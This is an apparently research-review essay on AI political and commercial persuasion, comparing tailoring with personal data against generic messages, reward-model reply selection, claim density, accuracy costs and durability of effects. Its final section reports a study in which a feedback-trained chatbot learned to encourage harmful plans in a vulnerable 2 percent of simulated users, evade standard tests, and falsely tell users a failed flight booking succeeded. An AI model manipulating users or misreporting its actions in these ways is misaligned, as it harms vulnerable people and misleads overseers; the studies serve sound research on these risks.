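Hackenburg and Margetts tested GPT-4's predictions on 8,587 people and four policy issues, using messages of about 200 words. Some people read a message tailored to their own traits, some read one tailored to traits they didn't have, and others read the best generic message GPT-4 could write. The table shows the effect of each kind of message in percentage points, compared with a control group. The averages give more weight to more precise estimates.

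| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic messages did 1.4 points better than the tailored ones. If both kinds worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 23 percent of such experiments (P = 0.226). The result is compatible with anything from a 3.6-point disadvantage for tailoring to an advantage of about 0.8 points. On China and NATO, though, the generic message did better by more than chance would easily explain. GPT-4 used between one and nine traits about each person, and each extra trait changed the effect by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

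On NATO, the tailored messages also moved people 4.7 points more than the wrongly tailored ones, so a study that left out the generic message would have made tailoring look very effective.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for the lack of a gain. The best arguments for a policy may depend little on who is reading them. GPT-4 may have been inaccurate about what particular groups of Americans believe. Or its post-training may have pushed it towards the most common opinion in each group, so that it wrote for a stereotypical Democrat instead of the individual reader. A better model could overcome the second and third problems, but not the first.

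Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on political topics in schools, with 1,819. GPT-4 usually argued against the view the person already held. For the tailored messages, it received the person's religion, income, occupation, party and other details, with instructions not to mention them openly. Both the generic and the tailored messages changed people's attitudes, and most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a 1-point advantage for tailoring, which would be a substantial addition to a 3-point effect.

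The team also had a language model summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The wording of the full messages differed between conditions, but the summaries overlapped strongly. GPT-4 had mostly put the same arguments in different words for different people. That was useful for isolating the effect of customization, but the experiments provide little evidence about a campaign that gives shop owners one argument and cleaners another.

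### Messages that people rate as persuasive

Experiments on personality have found more support for tailoring, but most asked people how persuasive a message was without measuring whether it changed their minds. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) first asked people in Britain to rate ten real political adverts from Facebook. People gave slightly higher ratings to adverts whose wording matched their level of openness. The researchers then used GPT-3 and the newer ChatGPT to rewrite adverts for people high or low in openness, and showed about 800 people a randomly chosen version of each advert.

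The effect of a better fit narrowly missed statistical significance with the GPT-3 adverts. It was significant but tiny with the ChatGPT adverts, where an advert that fitted a person one standard deviation better scored 0.03 points higher on a five-point scale. Simchon and colleagues calculate that improving the fit from typical to perfect would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, but they count anyone who rates the advert above the midpoint as persuaded. Nobody in the experiments with generated adverts rated a version written for people in general.

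They defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That leaves about 83 percent of the variance unexplained, which is a lot when the messages differ so little. Ratings can also change without a change in attitudes or intentions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to people's physiological reactions, describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their decisions to donate. The paper therefore treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

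*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) measured what people would pay as well as how they rated adverts. Sandra Matz had led the Facebook experiments with adverts aimed at introverts and extraverts, and this time her team had OpenAI's models write the adverts. Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, 30 of 33 tests pointed in the expected direction and 20 were significant. In one experiment, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an advert written for extraverts. When the team repeated the experiment with each person seeing only one version of the advert, people still rated the matching advert higher, but the effect on what they would pay almost disappeared.

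Only the last experiment compared tailored adverts with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote adverts for 297 people based on each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, though the 95 percent interval runs from about $5 to $230. For Nike trainers, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

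The model had more to tailor in the adverts for Rome than in the adverts for trainers. Extraverts read about dancing until sunrise, people high in openness read about art and architecture, and people low in conscientiousness read that they could sleep in. Each group was offered almost a different holiday, while the shoes were the same for everyone. A campaign for a single policy is usually more like the trainer adverts, because everyone is offered the same policy.

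In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) also found that matching seemed to work for one trait but not another. They showed 400 people one-line phone adverts written by GPT-3.5 or by humans. Among people who saw GPT-3.5's advert for high openness, those with the trait rated the product at 4.14 out of 5 and those without it at 3.71. The advert for high neuroticism didn't get higher ratings from people with that trait. But comparing how different people respond to the same advert doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because people high in openness might be more enthusiastic about new phones whatever the advert says.

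In a second study, 800 people chose between complete adverts with pictures that used general principles of persuasion, such as expert endorsement. They preferred the AI adverts to the human ones by 59.1 to 40.9 percent, whereas choices in the personality study had split almost evenly. These results don't show that general principles work better than tailoring, because the second study used much newer models and both studies compared AI with human writers, not tailored adverts with generic ones.

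### Does the model need to know someone's personality?

Teeny and Matz responded to Hackenburg and Margetts in a letter to the journal. They argued that GPT-4 had hardly personalized the messages, and that a null result was to be expected when messages were tailored to "simple sociodemographics" rather than rich psychological characteristics. They wanted researchers to ask when AI improves personalized persuasion, not whether it does.

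Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept the first point. Their participants barely noticed the tailoring. People who read a tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely to say it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They reject the second point because party, age, race and gender have a large influence on political attitudes, and because campaigns have these data. They add that they measured attitude change in a large randomized experiment, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz relied on. They also say they claimed only that current models don't guarantee a gain from tailoring, not that tailoring doesn't work.

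Party and age shape people's attitudes, but that doesn't show that they determine which message works best. Even so, Tappin's experiment found that a single trait such as party can be enough to tailor messages when researchers have measured how people respond to each advert. So the demographic data may have been good enough, and the weak point may have been GPT-4's predictions.

The obvious way to settle the dispute is to tailor some messages to people's personalities, write others for everyone, and measure political opinions before and after. Neither side's own experiments did that. Teeny remains impressed by the technology, which he calls "the industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*. He and Matz have since built a framework for studying it.

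### When the profile is wrong

Voter files and advertising profiles contain mistakes, so a sender also needs to know how much wrong tailoring weakens a message. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured this by giving each participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities, each with its own post asking for donations. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to a false profile. A religious, right-leaning older man, for example, would see a post meant for a young, left-leaning woman who wasn't religious.

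In the first study, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1 percent and wrongly tailored posts 11.0 percent. Correct tailoring raised donations by about 23 percent over generic posts, or about a quarter of a cent per post. Some of that gain may have been taken from the other charities, because everyone was dividing a fixed sum.

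Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts, so better writing by the model can't explain why tailoring helped only in the second. The human writers were different. In the first study, they were students and graduates trained in behavioural science who wrote for assigned groups. In the second, they were ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The second group may have understood their readers better, but the advantage of tailoring didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the difference between the studies could also be due to chance.

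People's ratings followed a different pattern from their donations. In the second study, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94, and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Ratings of the human-written posts were about the same whether the tailoring was right or wrong. Perhaps the model made the intended audience more obvious than the human writers did, so readers noticed when they weren't part of it.

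Wrong tailoring also hurt in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, making messages about 3 points less effective than a generic one. Suppose a better model gained 1 point over the generic message when the profile was right, and still lost 3 when it was wrong. Tailoring would then break even if a quarter of the profiles were wrong. Real errors are usually less drastic than the reversed profiles in the donation studies, since a voter file might get someone's party wrong but their age right. Even so, a campaign with unreliable data could do better with a generic message.

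### An 81 percent rise compared with what?

The best-known evidence that personal data make a model more persuasive comes from debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant and argued a randomly assigned side. Some opponents, both human and AI, also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the team measured how far they had moved towards the opponent's side.

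GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 percent compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. This figure combines the effect of replacing the human with the effect of adding the data. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9 percent over the same human baseline, which could be due to chance (P = 0.30). Human opponents with personal data did 15.7 percent worse than those without, which could also be due to chance. They had only a few minutes to read the information and work it into an argument.

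An 81.2 percent rise in the odds means a smaller percentage rise in the number of people persuaded. Suppose 30 people in 100 end up above some level of agreement after debating a human, which is odds of 30 to 70. GPT-4 without data would raise the 30 to about 34, and GPT-4 with data would raise it to about 44. Salvi and colleagues also say that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4 percent.

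Comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it shows what the data added. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (P = 0.07). The original article had reported a significant difference (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. The team now advises caution in crediting the advantage over humans to personalization alone. Each version of GPT-4 had debated only 150 people. If the true effect is as large as the estimate, the team would have needed about 350 in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

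Two later papers report the 81.2 percent figure in ways that could easily lead a reader to conclude that personal data alone nearly doubled GPT-4's persuasiveness. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, first attribute the figure to personalization, though they correctly name the human baseline. They then call it an increase in "the probability of persuasion with personalization", which mistakes odds for probability and leaves out the switch from human to AI. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* quotes the figure without saying what GPT-4 with personal data was compared with.

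GPT-4 did less well in Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment. They had 835 people read texts on ten questions, chosen because many people in the debates had changed their minds about them. The texts GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) doesn't settle the question either, because only one of its 12 comparisons of AI and human persuasion involved personalization, and that one came from Salvi's debates.

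### What people tell a chatbot themselves

Even without personal data, GPT-4 could respond to what its opponents said in the debates. An experiment that compares chatbots with and without personal profiles therefore measures only what the profile adds to a chatbot that can already adapt its replies to the person.

Thomas Costello and colleagues showed in 2024 how specific this adaptation can be. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over several rounds. According to Caffier and colleagues, this reduced belief by about 20 percent among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. The believers themselves supplied the useful information, which no voter file would have contained.

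In the follow-up study *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the dialogues worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being recognized as AI, not because of it. These findings suggest that what the chatbot says matters more than trust in machines. They don't show how much of the effect comes from answering the person's own evidence, and a good general rebuttal of the conspiracy theory might have done nearly as well.

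*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a similar procedure for misconceptions about economics. The team gave ChatGPT the question and the person's answer, then told it to choose its arguments, tone and style strategically over three rounds. The instructions were the same for everyone, so the adaptation came from a single survey answer and whatever the person typed.

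Argyle and colleagues came closest to measuring what conversation adds. Besides single messages, they tested a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case. It was not clearly more persuasive than one generic message, even though GPT-4 also had the person's background data. They also tried motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. GPT-4 offered no new arguments and worked with whatever the person brought up. This was the most adaptive of the four approaches but often the least effective, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. Drawing out people's own reasons seems to do little to persuade them if the model adds nothing new.

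But conversations differ from single messages in other ways, such as their length and the effort people put in. To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers could have every participant talk to a chatbot but give some of them replies written for another person who holds the same opinion for different reasons. If those replies were equally persuasive, answering people's own objections would add nothing.

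### Why the studies disagree

The table leaves out the human opponents in the debates and shows what each study can say about tailoring itself.

| Study | Alternative to correct tailoring | Outcome | Was correct tailoring better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic message | Changed opinions | No clear difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic message | Changed opinions | No clear difference |
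| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal data | Changed opinions | Possibly (P = 0.07) |
| Caffier and colleagues | Generic post | Donations | In one study of two |
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | Generic advert | Ratings and stated spending | For Rome, not clearly for trainers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Adverts that fitted less well | Ratings | Slightly |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Same advert, people without the trait | Ratings | For openness, not neuroticism |

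Studies probably disagree mostly because they compare tailored messages with different things. A message tailored to someone's type often persuades them more than one written for the opposite type, but not consistently more than a generic one. Some studies don't isolate the effect of tailoring. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people moved closer to the truth after personalized replies from a bot, but the control group had no bot, so generic replies might have worked just as well.

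The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on the outcome used, though ratings don't always exaggerate it. In the second donation study, tailoring raised donations but not the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts. It is harder to tell whether personality is more useful than demographics, because the studies that used personality also tended to use ratings and to advertise products. Most of the experiments were small, and none of those in the table could have reliably detected the average gain of 0.43 points from personalization that Hackenburg and colleagues later estimated from 76,977 people.

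Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or older models. Newer models may better predict what suits each reader, as Hackenburg and Margetts expected. But the generic messages could also be improved, since none had been chosen as the best in a large message test. A message written for one person has only one reader, so a campaign can't test it this way and can only test the instructions that produce such messages.

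## How do the two compare within the same AI experiments?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested both giving a model personal data and letting it learn from other people's reactions. The trials that gave GPT-4 personal data did not test the second. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The article appeared in *Science* in December 2025, with the same headline figures as the July preprint.

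Each participant rated three statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The treatment group then discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no such conversation, and everyone rated the statements again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and a typical one moved opinions by about 9 points. Random assignment determined which model a person talked to, which strategy it followed and whether it had data about the person. In the last two experiments, it also determined whether a reward model chose the replies. The methods were therefore tested on the same scale and with the same kind of participant, which makes their gains much easier to compare than results from separate trials.

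### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

The reward model worked as follows:

1. Tens of thousands of people discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and the team recorded how far each person's rating moved. This gave 56,283 conversations to learn from.
2. The team trained another copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how much the person's opinion would change.
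3. In each new conversation, the model doing the talking drafted at least 12 possible replies at every turn, or 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the talking model drafted its next set of replies.

A seven-turn conversation took at least 84 drafts, of which the participant read seven. The method leaves the conversational model unchanged, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

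Hackenburg and colleagues call this a form of post-training. Treating it as learning from a large population, like message testing, is an interpretation that fits imperfectly. The reward model's input also includes what the current participant has typed, so a reply may score highly because it answers that person's objection rather than because it would work on anyone. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting to the individual.

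The team first used the reward model with the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, and it added 2.32 points to their persuasive effect. The small version's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

The reward model added much less to the persuasive effect of the best commercial models of the time. It changed their effect by −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This fits the formula for message testing, in which a smaller message spread means a smaller gain. The larger number of drafts in the third experiment can't explain much of the difference between the two results,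 since going from 12 to 20 drafts raises the multiplier only from 1.63 to 1.87. The two experiments used partly different models, and their reported uncertainty implies that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

The reward model could probably increase persuasion more than it did. It selected only among drafts that followed the same persuasion strategy, so it could not replace a weak strategy with a strong one.

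Imitation was less successful. Training the two Llama models to copy 9,270 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (P = 0.23). A likely reason is that some of these conversations may have produced large changes of opinion because the person was easy to persuade or answered carelessly the second time, rather than because the arguments were good. The reward model was also trained on failures, so it could learn what distinguished them from the successes.

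### Three ways of adding personal data

In the first experiment, the team personalized the conversations by putting each participant's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, into the talking model's instructions.

In the second, the team trained models on a mixture of conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the rating, the explanation and nine other details, such as age, gender, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the remaining method, used in the second and third experiments, the team gave the same information to the reward model so that it could pick the draft most likely to persuade that person. The team randomized whether the reward model received the information in each conversation.

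Tailoring added 0.43 points across all methods and experiments, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The table compares this with the other gains.

| What changed | Gain (points) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | P < 0.001 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | P = 0.003 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 | P = 0.23 |
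| Instructions to use information, compared with basic instructions | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Tailoring, all methods | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |

For the open models, the reward model increased persuasion more than five times as much as tailoring did. For the commercial models, its advantage was only 0.2 points, and if the two estimates are independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.7 points. Someone using a leading commercial model in 2025 could not have used these results to choose between a reward model and personal data.

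Hackenburg and colleagues also base their case for post-training on two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. That is the largest gain from post-training in the study, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. The comparison therefore shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but not that the gain came from learning from people's changes of opinion.

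The estimated effect of tailoring is small but clearly above zero, and tailoring adds about a twentieth to the effect of a typical conversation. Its supporters can reasonably object that the models had little personal data, with no personality profile, no record of purchases or reading, and no memory of earlier conversations. Like Teeny and Matz, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that tailoring needs richer psychological data.

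But participants' explanations of their own views are more useful for tailoring than the information most campaigns have. A voter file may record that someone is a 50-year-old Conservative, but not that she opposes a new railway because it would run past her village. Even a model without personal data could learn this if she mentioned it, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of having such information beforehand.

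### The winning instructions

The study also included a more ordinary message test, in which the team gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. One set just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it, for instance, to tell stories or to describe what other people think.

Instructions to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points for the basic instructions. The second-best instructions beat the basic ones by 1.37 points. Two strategies that depend heavily on the individual did worse than the basic instructions: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

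The generic strategy's apparent advantage did not carry over to other models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information instructions to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about the American minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, these instructions raised support for the model's side by 19.6 percentage points on immigration and 13.9 on the minimum wage. A plain request to persuade did about as well, raising support by 21.0 and 13.3 points.

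The information instructions had very different effects across models, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, they raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. These estimates are imprecise, but the first experiment, which was larger, also found a drop for GPT-4.1, from 17.1 to 12.7.

A sender that gave GPT-5 the winning instructions from 2025 might therefore have lost almost half its persuasive effect. A sender that relies on testing has to test again whenever the model changes, as campaigns do in each new election.

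### Why more claims might persuade more people

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of the information instructions to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation of 0.87).

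Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instructions and fewer than 10 with the other instructions. Across all combinations of model, training and instructions, information density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

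The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. The open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation when the reward model chose their replies. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the reward model added 2.32. Unless each claim added far more in these models, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better claims or better wording.

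Researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, either. Instructions to use evidence may change a model's tone and structure along with its claims. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten persuasion strategies, and found no link between persuasion and the use of sources and numbers. Calls to action had the strongest link, but that doesn't prove they work, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who already seems convinced.

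In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the quantity of information directly. They collected 18,978 text conversations in which 6,923 people talked to either a human or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

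In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points. In the first, it moved them 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The team then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the team held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7.

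This is good evidence that AI's advantage came from how much it could say, but weaker evidence that claims in particular were responsible, because the limits also made the AI slower and its messages shorter. Still, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and claims predicted persuasion better than words did. Each additional claim also seems to add less as the number of claims grows. When the AI made 25 fewer claims, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim, compared with 0.30 in the earlier study, where conversations contained far fewer claims.

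The experiments compared kinds of persuader, not models with and without personal profiles, so they did not test tailoring directly. They do show that AI can beat experts with a generic strategy. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Choosing the best human would not have helped much either, because individuals within each group differed little in persuasiveness. The standard deviation was about 0.7 points, so even the best of the 56 debaters would probably have been less than 2 points better than the average one.

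Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list may also work because it is more likely to include the argument that suits the reader. A leaflet about the minimum wage may have room for either fairness or local shops, so its sender needs to know which one the reader cares about. A chatbot that makes 37 claims can cover both, and a shop owner can notice the part about shops. If so, people do differ in what persuades them, but a sender with enough room doesn't need to know how. This would also help explain why personal data added so little to long conversations, though the data could still be useful for a short advert.

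### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check the claims from the 2025 experiments. It rated 81 percent of them as more accurate than not. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- With the information instructions, 62 percent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other instructions.
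- The newer version of GPT-4o, which was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, had a share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower.
- The reward model lowered the open models' share by 2.2 points. Imitating earlier conversations, which hardly made them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9.

The team also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, given the combination of AI model, training, instructions and personal data. These moved people by 15.9 points. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent in a typical conversation. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

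The inaccurate claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the team told the large Llama model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, the loss of accuracy depends on how much a model knows and how careful it is, and better models could avoid some of it. The 2026 experiments fit this explanation, since some newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

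In 2026, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. A reward model trained only on changes of opinion will therefore get almost no signal that a claim is false, so the people who train it have to add that signal themselves.

### Opinions and signatures

The most effective strategy for changing opinions may not be the most effective for prompting action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies in that experiment, the information strategy changed opinions the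 most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points.

The strategy that increased signatures most, by 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the other techniques during the conversation. This may support adapting to the individual, but the advantage was modest, since the second-best strategy gained 21.2 points. The strategies differed much less in their effect on signatures than on opinions, where the strongest had more than ten times the effect of the weakest. Testing strategies is therefore less useful for gathering signatures than for changing opinions.

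How well a method changed opinions did not correlate with how well it produced signatures. A reward model trained on changes of opinion, such as the 2025 one, could easily select the wrong replies for a petition drive. The right audience also differs, because opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters.

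### What is left after a month

One month after the first experiment in 2025, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect. If the 0.43-point gain from tailoring faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points would remain.

The 2026 team waited longer, returning in September 2026 to 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In another experiment, where people could donate from a £1 bonus, AI had raised 14.7 pence more per person for Save the Children than professional canvassers had. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

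If the effect had kept fading at the rate of that first month, only about 1 percent of it would have been left after five months. Instead, 14 percent remained, which suggests that most of the loss comes early and a small part of the change lasts, though the two studies used different models and issues.

All these participants had agreed to take surveys for money, and could hardly ignore the chatbot the way they might ignore an advert. Whether people would choose to pay attention matters because the methods that increased persuasion most did so in conversations. In the 2025 study, talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. A much smaller experiment by Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation. Even with the 2025 figures, replacing the message with a conversation increases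 the total persuasive effect only if at least two thirds of the people who would have read the message are willing to have the conversation.

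## Can training on many users' reactions teach a model to tailor?

An algorithm trained to find what works across many people can learn to tailor its messages without anyone planning it. The simplest example is the contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options, observes how people respond and learns which option suits which kind of person. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to find out which one pays best while playing them.

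Suppose the minimum-wage campaign wants signatures on a petition and can send either its fairness message or its message about local shops. It has 100,000 people to write to, half of them under 40. The algorithm starts by sending each message to 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, and gets these results:

| Signatures per 1,000 people | Fairness message | Shops message |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40 | 10 |
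| 40 and over | 20 | 40 |

The algorithm then sends the fairness message to the remaining younger people and the shops message to the remaining older ones. If the rates hold, 4 percent of those 96,000 people sign, giving 3,840 signatures. An algorithm that ignored age would count 60 signatures for fairness and 50 for shops, send everyone the fairness message and collect 2,880. Its choice would also be less reliable, because luck would make the worse message look better overall about one time in six, but would reverse the order among older people less than one time in a hundred. This contrast arises because the age groups in this example differ so much. With smaller differences, the algorithm would need far more people to learn which message works better for each group.

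Real bandits usually have no separate test phase. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a common method, called Thompson sampling, for choosing among four types of message about exercise:

1. The algorithm reads the person's traits, such as how confident they are that they can exercise.
2. It draws at random one set of message effects that fits the data so far.
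3. It sends the message that would work best if that draw were correct.
4. It records the response and updates its estimates.

Early on, the draws vary widely, so the algorithm tries all the options. As data accumulate, the draws vary less, and the algorithm mostly sends each kind of person the message that has worked for similar people. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023) runs three such algorithms side by side to choose a message's framing, its link and the kind of interaction it offers.

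The petition algorithm is designed only to maximize the total number of signatures. It treats the age groups differently because doing so raises that total, without anyone instructing it to. Training a language model on users' ratings could have the same result. The model would then tailor its replies to the conversation so far instead of to age, and it could choose among any number of replies instead of two messages.

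### Harmful advice for 2 percent of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this happening with users simulated by other language models. They began with a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to the simulated users, who gave each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the team trained the model to write more of what earned a thumbs up.

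In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence. The team gave 2 percent of them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had these users reward encouragement. The others had independent characters and rewarded sound advice. After training, the model encouraged the 2 percent in their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else. This also happened when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, so any clue that correlated with the ratings was enough for the model to treat the two groups differently.

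Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Averages hide this kind of harm. If replies to the 2 percent became 50 points worse on some scale, the average across all users would change by only 1 point.

Filtering the training data and adding safety data both worked poorly as remedies. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book flights with a tool that failed, and learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The team then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped making this false claim but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. For the therapy chatbot, mixing in conventional safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

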